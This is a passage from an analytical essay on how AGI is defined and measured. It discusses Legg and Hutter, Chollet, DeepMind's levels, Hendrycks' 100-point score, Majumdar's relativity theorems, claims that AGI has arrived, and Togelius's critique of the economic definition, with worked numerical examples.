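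*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though nearly all environments are more complex.

The reference machine is a missing parameter, like the comparison that "tall" requires. Anyone can choose one, though the choice is hard to justify. The emphasis on simple environments is a bigger problem for anyone interested in jobs. Describing the work of settling insurance claims presumably takes a very long program, so this work would have almost no weight. A system that could do all the world's office work might barely outscore one that was good only at very simple puzzles.

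The score also can't be computed, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. Legg and Hutter compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which requires that the sequence have no regularities of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, but statisticians still use the definition and test for as many as they can. If this is a reasonable way to treat randomness, the lack of a complete test doesn't make intelligence meaningless either.

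### Performance or efficient learning

Chollet's measure differs most clearly from Legg and Hutter's for a machine that doesn't learn. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. A machine with a table large enough to cover every environment would score very high on Legg and Hutter's measure, and they say explicitly that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, allowing for what its designers built in. This machine would get no credit for its answers, because its designers built in the whole table.

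The measures partly agree about speed. An agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way, so Legg and Hutter's formula favours agents that learn quickly from data. But Legg and Hutter refuse to include computational efficiency. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

The economic definition supports Legg and Hutter here, because an employer who wants correct accounts has little reason to care whether they come from a table. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting what a system will do when the work changes. A table that covered today's tax law would be useless after a reform, whereas a good learner would need only a little retraining.

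### Are people general?

Some critics say that even human intelligence is not general. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

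*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues at length that human intelligence is not general, so it makes no sense to define AGI by reference to it. According to the paper, evolution gave people the abilities they needed to survive. They perform badly outside that range, and they don't notice because they compare themselves with one another. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but he is good only by human standards, since any decent chess program beats him and such programs are no longer difficult to write. People also can't echolocate, as some animals can.

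The chess example is about how well people do one task, but generality depends on how many tasks they can do. A person who is mediocre at a thousand tasks is more general than a program that is unbeatable at one. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Echolocation is a better example because people can't do it at all without instruments. It shows that human ability has limits, which Hassabis doesn't deny.

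Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he claims that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because brains are approximate Turing machines. (A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that can carry out any algorithm.) Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and reply that even if it is true, people have limited time, memory and attention, so in practice they can handle only a "tiny sliver" of all possible problems.

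Neither argument settles whether people are general in the ordinary sense. Hassabis's theoretical point sets the standard too low, since an old laptop is also an approximate Turing machine and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. The reply's standard is too high for any system to meet because, as with the 100 boxes, nearly all possible functions have no pattern to learn.

Hassabis also has a better argument, which is that people evolved as hunter-gatherers but went on to invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. A sceptic could discount chess, because people naturally invent games they are able to play, but not aircraft, because nobody chose the laws of aerodynamics to suit the human mind. So human ability extends well beyond the problems that shaped it, and it is fair to call that ability "general" if generality comes in degrees.

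### Adaptability as a replacement

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a useful definition must pass three tests. It must be *feasible*, so that something could in principle satisfy it. It must be *internally consistent*, which they take to mean that a definition of generality must describe something truly general. It must also be *assessable*, with a clear way to measure progress. They conclude that every existing definition of AGI fails at least one test.

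One objection to Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence is that no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. But the formula doesn't set a minimum score for intelligence, so a system that does badly in most environments just gets a lower score.

The economic definition appears twice in their list of failures, for different reasons. It is first listed as inconsistent, because economically valuable work is only a subset of all tasks and is therefore "clearly not General". This is a complaint about the name, and a category can be clear even if its name is inaccurate. Zoologists can identify guinea pigs even though they aren't pigs. OpenAI's wording doesn't require unlimited generality.

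In response to the possible objection that this is only semantics, the paper argues that the wording of a field's goal matters because a mistaken idea of generality can lead researchers to imitate people when they could aim for something better. That may be a good reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't make the economic definition contradictory.

The second fault is that nobody could assess performance against an ever-growing set of tasks. This is a real difficulty, especially if automation keeps creating new work, but testers could list the tasks that exist on a given date and evaluate a system on a fair sample of them.

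The paper proposes replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The paper measures SAI by how quickly a system learns new tasks, because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited and a checklist of them would never be complete.

Measuring how fast a system learns still requires a list of tasks, though. One system might learn bookkeeping in a day and welding in a year, and another the reverse, so somebody has to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. The paper leaves "utility" undefined and mentions economic value as one possible meaning. Under that meaning, SAI would resemble a stricter form of the economic definition, with "any task" in place of "most" and the ability to learn a task in place of the ability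 to do it already. Apprentice, which can learn any desk job in three months, would come closer to qualifying than Clerk. SAI also requires a system to *exceed* people at any task, but no system can be more accurate than a cashier who always gives the right change.

The paper also argues that specialized systems will outperform general ones in practice, because the more tasks a system with limited energy takes on, the less energy it can devote to each. Its example is AlphaFold, which became extremely good at predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers aimed at nothing else. The paper concludes that different AI systems should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

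This argument is weaker when tasks have something in common. A system that has learned to read doesn't have to learn again for each profession. The authors accept that training on several tasks can help in such cases, but point out that it can also hurt when tasks compete for capacity. Some large models deal with this by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. This is evidence for specialisation, as the authors say, but a company that used such a model for all its office work would still be using one system.

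The economic definition also sets a lower standard than theirs, because it compares machines with people rather than with the best possible specialist machine. A general system might be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and worse than a purpose-built robot at laundry, but still better than any person at both.

### What the relativity theorems prove

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove mathematically that AGI is undefined unless a speaker adds several details. If "solve any problem" covers every problem, he argues, it includes some that no algorithm can solve, such as determining for any program whether it will ever finish. If it covers only a restricted class, "universal problem solver" is just a new name for competence in a bounded domain. The first point is right, but the second is less damaging than it sounds, because a bounded domain can be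 as large as all the work that people do for pay.

His own definition makes AGI a relation between an agent and four other things:

- a family of tasks
- a distribution that says how likely, or how important, each task is
- a measure of performance
- a budget of resources such as time, memory and computing power

The agent must then satisfy nine conditions, which is much more than the OpenAI charter requires. The most important is *breadth*, which means reaching a set standard on a task drawn from the distribution, with at most a stated probability of failure. The others concern adapting to a task, transferring skills, combining them, coping with small changes, pursuing goals autonomously, using tools, judging its own confidence and respecting constraints.

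The first theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof puts all the weight on one task that the agent does well, and then all of it on one that the agent does badly. The proof is correct, but these distributions are extreme, and nobody would choose one to represent the economy. Realistic weights can also change the result. Clerk narrowly meets the charter's standard when tasks are weighted by wages. But if cognitive work accounted for only 50 percent of hours, weighting by hours would reduce Clerk's share to 45 percent, and it would miss the standard.

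In a second theorem, on *fragility*, Majumdar claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop an agent from being AGI if there is any task at which it fails. But his proof requires the change to be larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. If the definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks and an agent fails on 1 percent, someone would have to move about 4 percent of the total weight onto tasks at which it fails before it stopped qualifying. Only an agent already at the limit is vulnerable to tiny changes, as with any pass mark.

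The theorem about robustness has a similar gap. Under the theorem, a guarantee of robustness fails if small changes harm performance on any share of tasks above zero. But the proof works only when the guarantee allows a share of zero. If the guarantee allows harm on 5 percent of tasks and the changes cause harm on only 1 percent, the agent still meets it.

Majumdar also shows that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average score under any distribution equals its score on its worst task. He infers that nobody can define AGI independently of a distribution. But his result also implies, though he doesn't say so, that an agent above the threshold on *every* task has an average above the threshold however one weights the tasks. The supposition covers every economically valuable cognitive task, so it doesn't depend on the weights, provided that the list of tasks is fixed. The charter's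 definition does need weights because it says "most".

The paper's strongest claim is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is AGI. This relies on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always determine whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The difficulty is that a program may run forever, so an observer can't know whether to keep waiting. But Majumdar's agents have a time limit, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a tester from running an agent on each of a finite list of tasks, stopping it when its time runs out, and recording the score.

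Even where the theorem does apply, an undecidable question can still have a clear meaning. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever print the number 7, but the question is clear, and for many programs the answer is easy to find. Similarly, economists could still test a particular agent without a method that works for every conceivable one.

Majumdar concludes that forecasts of AGI are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks and the method of evaluation. This is a sensible rule for stating forecasts. The economic definition partly meets it by using paid work as the family of tasks and human performance as the standard, but it still needs weights for the tasks, a date for the task list, and a limit on cost. Once a forecaster provides these, the theorems give no reason to call the forecast meaningless.

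### Abilities that rise together

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to avoid the dispute over general intelligence in *The Singularity* (2010), his analysis of Good's argument that machines could design better machines. Chalmers didn't want the argument to depend on a single quantity called intelligence. The argument requires only some capacity whose growth makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with more of that capacity. Other abilities we care about, such as scientific reasoning, will also increase if they are correlated with this capacity.

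Chalmers's version of the argument depends on which abilities rise together, rather than on what intelligence is. Suppose that each generation of machines is 10 percent better at designing machines. If skill at medical research rises with skill at design, later generations will also be better at medical research, but if the two are unrelated, they could remain poor at it. The argument therefore still needs evidence that such abilities are correlated, and the correlation must hold for machines more capable than any that exist.

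There is good evidence that people's mental abilities correlate, and Spearman's *g* summarises this correlation. Legg and Hutter note that the correlation is compatible with many separate abilities, and that many psychologists picture a hierarchy with *g* at the top and specialised talents below it. For example, a person can have a high *g* and also an exceptional musical sense.

But the same correlation may not hold in machines. An intelligence test can estimate a person's wider ability from a few kinds of question because nobody is born as a collection of separate programs for answering those questions, but a computer could be such a collection. Legg and Hutter mention that this kind of machine might get a respectable IQ score and still be almost useless at anything outside the test. So anyone who infers from a machine's exam results that it could do a lawyer's job is assuming that the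 human correlation holds for machines too.

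## Human level: which people, and how many tasks

Calling a machine "human-level" has no definite meaning until someone states the *comparison group* (the people against whom testers measure it), a pass mark, such as beating half of those people, and a quantifier, such as "most tasks" or "every task". The term sounds like a single threshold because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. The definitions discussed here cover cognitive tasks in general, paid or unpaid.

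### Average people, experts and humanity

Fletcher and Khan observe that the AI companies' definitions could refer to the best person at each task, a random person, an average over everyone, or humanity as a whole. The choice matters most for specialised tasks. Almost nobody can translate a contract from Finnish into Korean, so a machine that got a third of the clauses right would easily beat the average person, but beating a professional translator would be much harder. The choice matters less for everyday tasks, such as hearing in a friend's voice that she is upset, because the average person is already good at them. A machine that knows a little about everything could therefore beat the average person at thousands of specialised tasks and still fall short at everyday ones.

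An expert meets the expert standard in one or two fields. Nobody matches the best person at every task, though some people may do so in their own speciality. The holder of the decathlon world record, for example, does not hold the world record in any of its ten events. Humanity as a whole sets a still higher standard, because large groups can design an airliner, which no individual could do, while others work on millions of other tasks. No human being would be at human level if the term meant matching either the best person at each task or humanity as a whole.

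Published definitions nevertheless range over most of this scale. The website Keep the Future Human uses "weak" AGI for general-purpose AI at the level of the average person and "partial" AGI for systems that perform most tasks at the level of human experts. At the strict end, *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that requires a machine to outperform the smartest humans in all human cognitive skills. *Four phases of AGI* notes that "as well or better than humans" has no upper bound, so people use the same term for both advanced chatbots and incomprehensibly superhuman machines.

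For the economic definition, the natural comparison is with the worker an employer would otherwise hire, who is usually neither the average person nor the best in the field.

### Most tasks and every task

Suppose a list contains 1,000 tasks, and a future system has a 99.9 percent chance of mastering each one, independently of the others. On average it will master 999 of them, and it will almost certainly master more than half. But the chance that it masters all of them is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. It has about a 55 percent chance of failing at just one or two tasks. The system would therefore probably not meet a definition that requires every task.

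A system that masters "most" tasks can be much weaker than one that masters all of them. With a 0.55 probability of mastering each task, a system would master more than half of them about 999 times out of 1,000. To have a 95 percent chance of mastering all of them, it would need a probability of about 0.99995 for each.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides the work. If they split each task into ten, and the system still had a 0.999 probability of mastering each one, its chance of mastering the whole list would fall from 37 percent to about 1 in 22,000.

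Real tasks aren't independent, because many of them depend on the same abilities. A system that can't read charts will fail at many jobs in finance, medicine and engineering, and improving that ability may fix all those failures together. If the 1,000 tasks came in 50 families of 20, and the system mastered each family entirely or not at all, its chance of mastering everything would be 0.999 to the 50th power, or about 95 percent. But the probabilities also vary from task to task. If the system has only a 10 percent chance of mastering one task, its chance of mastering all 1,000 can't be higher than 10 percent. The 37 percent figure illustrates that a system likely to master most tasks may still be unlikely to master every one, but it isn't reliable as a forecast.

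Correlation also affects how many people would count as human-level if the test required them to be above the median at everything. If ten mental abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. Even if each pair of abilities had a substantial correlation of 0.5, and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would pass. Each of a person's scores would then behave like a separate random draw minus a shared handicap drawn from the same distribution, and the person would be above the median in everything only if the handicap was the lowest of the eleven draws.

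Readers of *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 essay, disagreed about whether a system must have every human ability to count as AGI. One wanted no exceptions, because the term exists to contrast with narrow AI. Another expected that a real system would still lack a few abilities that seemed unimportant, and that people would be tempted to call it AGI anyway.

### Uneven ability

A system has *uneven ability* if it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Many researchers call such systems "jagged". According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), users can't easily predict where such a system will perform well and where it will make mistakes, because a small change in wording or formatting may turn a right answer into a wrong one. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants substantially with some realistic tasks but made their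 work worse on others that looked similar.

Definitions of AGI that once seemed interchangeable now classify the same machine differently, because machines' abilities are uneven. A person who passes a law exam can usually also remember a client's instructions next week, notice that a document is missing and learn a new filing system, so definitions that test knowledge, jobs or learning would all pick out roughly the same people. A machine can pass the exam and fail at the other tasks, so whether it counts as AGI can depend on which of these a definition tests.

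Unevenness also makes an average misleading. One hypothetical system scores 95 out of 100 on eight abilities and 10 on the other two, and a second scores 75 on all ten. The first has the higher average, 78 against 75, and is better at most abilities, but the second would be far safer to use unsupervised for a varied job.

### DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a grid of *performance*, or how well a system does compared with people, and *generality*, or the range of tasks at which it does that well.

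| Level | Standard | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | the voice assistant Siri |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | the grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
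| 5. Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold |

A general system reaches a level if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. It must also have metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals as competent at writing short essays and at simple coding, but only emerging at most tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI". The paper judged that Level 2, which no public system had reached, corresponded best to many earlier ideas of AGI.

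The 50th-percentile standard is more demanding than it sounds, because the comparison is only with adults who have the skill in question. To be competent at writing English, a system must match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. By the same principle, it would have to match the median tax lawyer to be competent at tax law. If the list of tasks included many specialised ones, no individual could reach Level 2.

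Morris and colleagues hesitate to say what proportion of tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high, though "probably" less than 100 percent. They also say that passing the majority of a benchmark is enough for practical purposes, but that a tester can show a system isn't AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system that passed 95 percent of the benchmark could succeed under the first rule and fail under the second. They answer that the remaining failures will eventually be too specialised or unusual to matter, which is reasonable, but somebody still has to judge when that has happened.

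Morris and colleagues also had to interpret other definitions to classify them. They place OpenAI's charter at Level 4, the 99th percentile, although the charter requires systems only to "outperform humans". If that means outperforming the median worker, Level 2 performance would be nearly enough. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreads the grid as putting current systems at competent narrow AI and denying them any level of genuine AGI. Morris and colleagues had in fact called the same chatbots competent at some tasks and Emerging AGI overall.

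Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, focused on the grid's other dimension, generality. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, they objected that the grid recognises only "narrow" and "general", and they proposed five degrees of generality based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. Their objection is a good one, since a system that can do a third of all office tasks fits neither category well.

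*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines whether the grid could settle a claim that AGI has arrived. It credits the grid with making breadth explicit and treating autonomy as a separate scale, so that a judge would know how much autonomy counts. But there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, and both tasks remain linked to DeepMind. If DeepMind used the grid to announce its own AGI, it would have a large say in the rules for judging the announcement.

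In March 2026, DeepMind researchers including Morris and Legg published a more detailed proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, testers would give a system and a sample of people the same set of many unpublished tasks under the same conditions. They would then plot the share of people the system beats on each faculty.

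The comparison group has also changed, from people skilled at each task to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma). A system at the 99th percentile of this group in reasoning could still be well below a research mathematician.

Burnell and colleagues set no overall pass mark for AGI. They think a system below the median in even one of their ten faculties will probably struggle with some real-world tasks, and one above the median in all ten should do well in many. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew a conclusion. These are predictions, because they plot only hypothetical systems. Good tests are still scarce for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and Burnell and colleagues say researchers haven't yet established how much each faculty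 matters for practical work.

### A score out of 100

The other detailed attempt, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), gives a single score. It requires an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchical map of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

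| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tests are based on those psychologists use on people. To test long-term memory storage, a system might have to recall the gist of a story it met earlier, or keep applying a user's correction without a reminder. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. The paper gives no scores for later models, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between the two the systems of 2026 have closed.

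"A Definition of AGI" weights its ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth, but other weights would give very different totals. If memory storage counted for half the score and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would get about 32. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven shared the remaining 40, it would get 74. Its score of 57 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57 percent of the way to AGI in any sense that would help predict a date. A score of 100 doesn't depend on the weights, because it requires full marks for every ability on the paper's short list.

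It is less clear that a well-educated adult would score 100. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that educated individuals frequently have, rather than the combined knowledge of all of them. But their examples of general knowledge include the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of *contrapposto* (a pose with the weight on one leg) in ancient sculpture. Many educated people know one of these, but far fewer know all three. Hendrycks and colleagues count knowledge important enough that most educated people have come across it, but those people may not be able to recall it in a test. Burnell and colleagues list this definition among earlier efforts, which they complain lack robust comparisons with human performance.

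Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as "human-level AI" rather than "economy-level AI", and say that their score doesn't directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. The score doesn't cover physical skills or the specialised know-how that employers pay for. A system could score 100 and still be unable to do a patent lawyer's job without training, while a system with no long-term memory might do a great deal of paid work if someone gave it the relevant files every morning.

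### The case that AGI has arrived

People have claimed since at least 2023 that AGI already exists. According to Fletcher and Khan, for instance, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI alleged that GPT-4 and two related models were a form of AGI. *AGI is Here* made the claim for two models released in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and called them "minimum viable AGI". It acknowledged that the models lacked bodies and that continuous learning was still unsolved. Its standard was low, requiring only that a system be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks, whether or not it succeeds.

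The most careful published case appeared in *Nature* the same month. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common informal definition: a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the article at length, reports their view that any exact threshold is arbitrary but that people can recognise clear cases. Humans are generally intelligent, and a pocket calculator isn't, although it is superhuman at arithmetic.

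Their main argument is that critics demand more of machines than of people. No individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so AGI shouldn't have to either. People also judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and the same kind of evidence should count for machines. Johnson, who wrote about the article for the authors' university, describes three tiers of evidence:

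- The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test at the same university, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time.
- The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is enough.

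They answer several objections by separating general intelligence from other human characteristics. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so intelligence doesn't require movement. An Oracle of Delphi that answered every question accurately but never started a conversation would still be intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require autonomy. A chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed one year, so models that learn from enormous amounts of data may still be intelligent.

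These replies are persuasive against anyone who demands perfection, but less successful with Chen and colleagues' own definition. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, objected that the article first defines AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans do and then dismisses some of those tasks as an "anthropocentric bias". If some cognitive tasks require a body or independent goals, a system that lacks both can't do them. It might still do "almost all" of the tasks, but showing this would require a fair sample of them. Olympiad medals are the best results from a few fields, and when ability is uneven, such results are poor evidence of performance on other tasks.

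### The case against

In *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that such claims rest on a fundamental confusion. Language models write fluently, score well on benchmarks and sometimes solve open problems in mathematics, but the three argue that none of this establishes general intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, introduces a longer version of the reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He argues there that developers can often game benchmarks, and that AGI has historically meant flexibility in the real world.

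Some critics also base an objection on how the models work. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher who commented at Daily Nous, raised the case of a giant look-up table like Block's, but that case doesn't affect definitions based on capability. He also argued that the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, given what we know about how engineers built the machine. This second argument matters even for capability-based definitions, because nobody can test every task, and any claim about "most tasks" therefore depends on inferring a system's untested abilities from its tested ones.

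Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, so he accepts at least one definition under which AGI is possible and a system could be shown to have reached it. He denies that current systems have done so.

### GPT-6 Astra as a borderline case

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 revived the dispute. Brockman, the company's president, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further, declaring that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he offered no definition or further evidence, and reports Marcus's complaint that such declarations only confuse the debate.

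The result that attracted the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The test puts a system into a game-like environment that is new to it, without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People solve essentially all of these environments.

Astra scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 percent under another. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that both scores came from the same model. The standard setup deletes the model's reasoning after every move, so that testers can compare models from different companies on equal terms. The other, a "provider adapter", lets Astra keep its reasoning between moves. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

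Both scores are correct. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with its competitors, but the higher one is arguably fairer for comparing it with people, because human players remember what they have just tried. They would presumably do much worse if they had to forget their reasoning after every move. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving human participants the same tools. They acknowledge that the system's measured intelligence then depends partly on the software around the model.

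The foundation did not accept even the higher score as proof of AGI because, according to Live Science, the test's environments are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Real workplaces are much less predictable. The test is good evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but it doesn't measure whether Astra can remember a client for six months or persuade two colleagues to stop arguing. OpenAI also reported lower scores on tests closer to real work, including 41.4 percent on one that involves automating multistep processes.

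### Disagreements about facts and about words

If both sides in these disputes had a complete record of what a system can and can't do, they would no longer disagree about the facts. Any remaining disagreement would be about what "AGI" means or which abilities matter.

Much of the dispute over the *Nature* article would remain. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form independent goals and usually act only when a user gives them a task. Their critics agree, and differ only about whether general intelligence requires autonomy. OpenAI's charter does require it, so Chen and colleagues could count a system as AGI when OpenAI would not, even if they agreed about the system itself. Definitions also differ on memory. One reader at Daily Nous compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe difficulty forming new memories, and thought such deficits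 were compatible with general intelligence. Under *A Definition of AGI*, a system with the same deficit could score at most 90 points.

Marcus's doubts about Astra are mostly empirical. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on launch day, he called the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the environments it explored. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Testers can investigate these doubts without first agreeing on a definition of AGI. They could change the rules of an environment halfway through, make some actions succeed only half the time, or give Astra a month of varied office work and count how often a person has to step in.

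## What counts as economically valuable

The economic definition doesn't specify when the work has to be valuable, but the work people pay for keeps changing, partly because machines take over some of it. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks this ruins the definition. He wrote a book arguing that AGI is undefinable, and according to NYU's *AGI's ETA*, he calls the concept a convenient fiction.

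### Togelius's argument

Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, argues in roughly four steps:

- When machines do some kind of work better than people, that work becomes cheap and people mostly stop doing it.
- People then find new work that others will pay for.
- Nobody can list this new work in advance.
- Machines will not be better than people at work that people took up in response to those same machines.

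The first three steps show only that the list of valuable work will change in ways nobody can foresee. Togelius needs the last step to conclude that people will stay ahead. He supports it with the historical record and calls the opposite view "preposterous". He points out that a thousand years ago, nobody could have imagined that few people would farm and many would be management consultants, rheumatologists or software developers.

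He also imagines taking a large language model to the distant past, along with a computer and a big battery. The model couldn't sow fields, milk cows or fight the enemy. It could give advice, but a farming economy can support only a few advisers, because nearly everyone else is busy producing food. Making good use of the model would require developing the whole economy first, which would take generations. The economic value of the same abilities can therefore differ greatly from one century to another.

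Togelius (2025) gives a longer version of the argument in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, starting with the best definition he can construct. AGI would be a system that can do perhaps 90 percent of economically important tasks, excluding those that require handling physical objects. It would need very little instruction, and its speed, cost and quality would be competitive with those of an average professional. This is much more precise than the definition in OpenAI's charter, since it states a threshold, a comparison group and a limit on cost.

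Togelius thinks even this definition is broken, because the tasks that count as important depend on the technology of the day. Spellchecking and typesetting no longer provide jobs, and highly trained monks copied books by hand until the printing press made that unnecessary. He argues that the definition, taken literally, implies that civilisation has "reached AGI several times".

His own wording doesn't imply that. Copying, typesetting and spellchecking never came close to 90 percent of all cognitive work. Farming once accounted for most work, but his definition excludes physical tasks. *AGI Defined*, a news article about DeepMind's levels of AGI, applies the joke to the charter, which doesn't exclude physical tasks. It says that because agriculture made up 70 percent of the world's work in the early 1900s, the internal combustion engine would have met the charter's definition. But the charter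 requires "highly autonomous systems", and tractors needed people to drive them and decide when to sow.

Togelius's two complaints are also in tension. The first, that people have reached AGI several times, implies that the definition is too easy to satisfy, while the second, that machines can never be better at the new work, implies that it is too hard. He reaches both conclusions by using two different lists of tasks. A *fixed task list* contains the valuable tasks of a stated year and doesn't change with the economy. A *moving task list* contains whatever is valuable at the time of measurement, including tasks that automation has created. Today's machines may do most of the work on a list from the year 1000, but not on today's list.

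### A two-task economy

An imaginary economy with only two tasks shows how much the choice matters. People spend 90 of their 100 units of money on task A and 10 on task B. A new machine then does A at a hundredth of the price, so people buy twice as much of it. They now spend 90 × 2 ÷ 100 = 1.8 units on A. If total spending stays at 100, the other 98.2 units go to B, which only people can do.

The work the machine took over makes up 90 percent of valuable work by the old weights, but only 1.8 percent by the new ones. Valuing the new quantities at the old prices gives an answer in between. If each unit of A and B originally cost 1, and the price of B hasn't changed, people now buy 180 units of A and 98.2 units of B, which puts the machine's share at about 65 percent.

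| Way of counting | A | B | Machine's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old quantities at old prices | 90 | 10 | 90 percent |
| New quantities at old prices | 180 | 98.2 | 65 percent |
| New quantities at new prices | 1.8 | 98.2 | 1.8 percent |

If AGI means outperforming people at most valuable work, the machine qualifies on the day of its invention, when A still accounts for 90 percent of spending. With a moving list, it stops qualifying once people adopt it and the price falls, even though it works as well as before. Togelius has this instability in mind, but it affects only forecasts and technologies already in wide use. When a system is new and hardly anyone has adopted it, the moving list is the same as a fixed list for that year. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, and Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed.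 They could have compared the model with the work people were doing that month, without predicting how jobs would change.

Economists who measure inflation face the same choice. In this economy, the goods people bought before the invention fell in price from 100 to 10.9, a drop of 89 percent. The goods people buy now would have cost 278.2 at the old prices and now cost 100, a drop of 64 percent. Both figures are correct, so statisticians state which year's purchases they use, and economists still treat inflation as a coherent concept.

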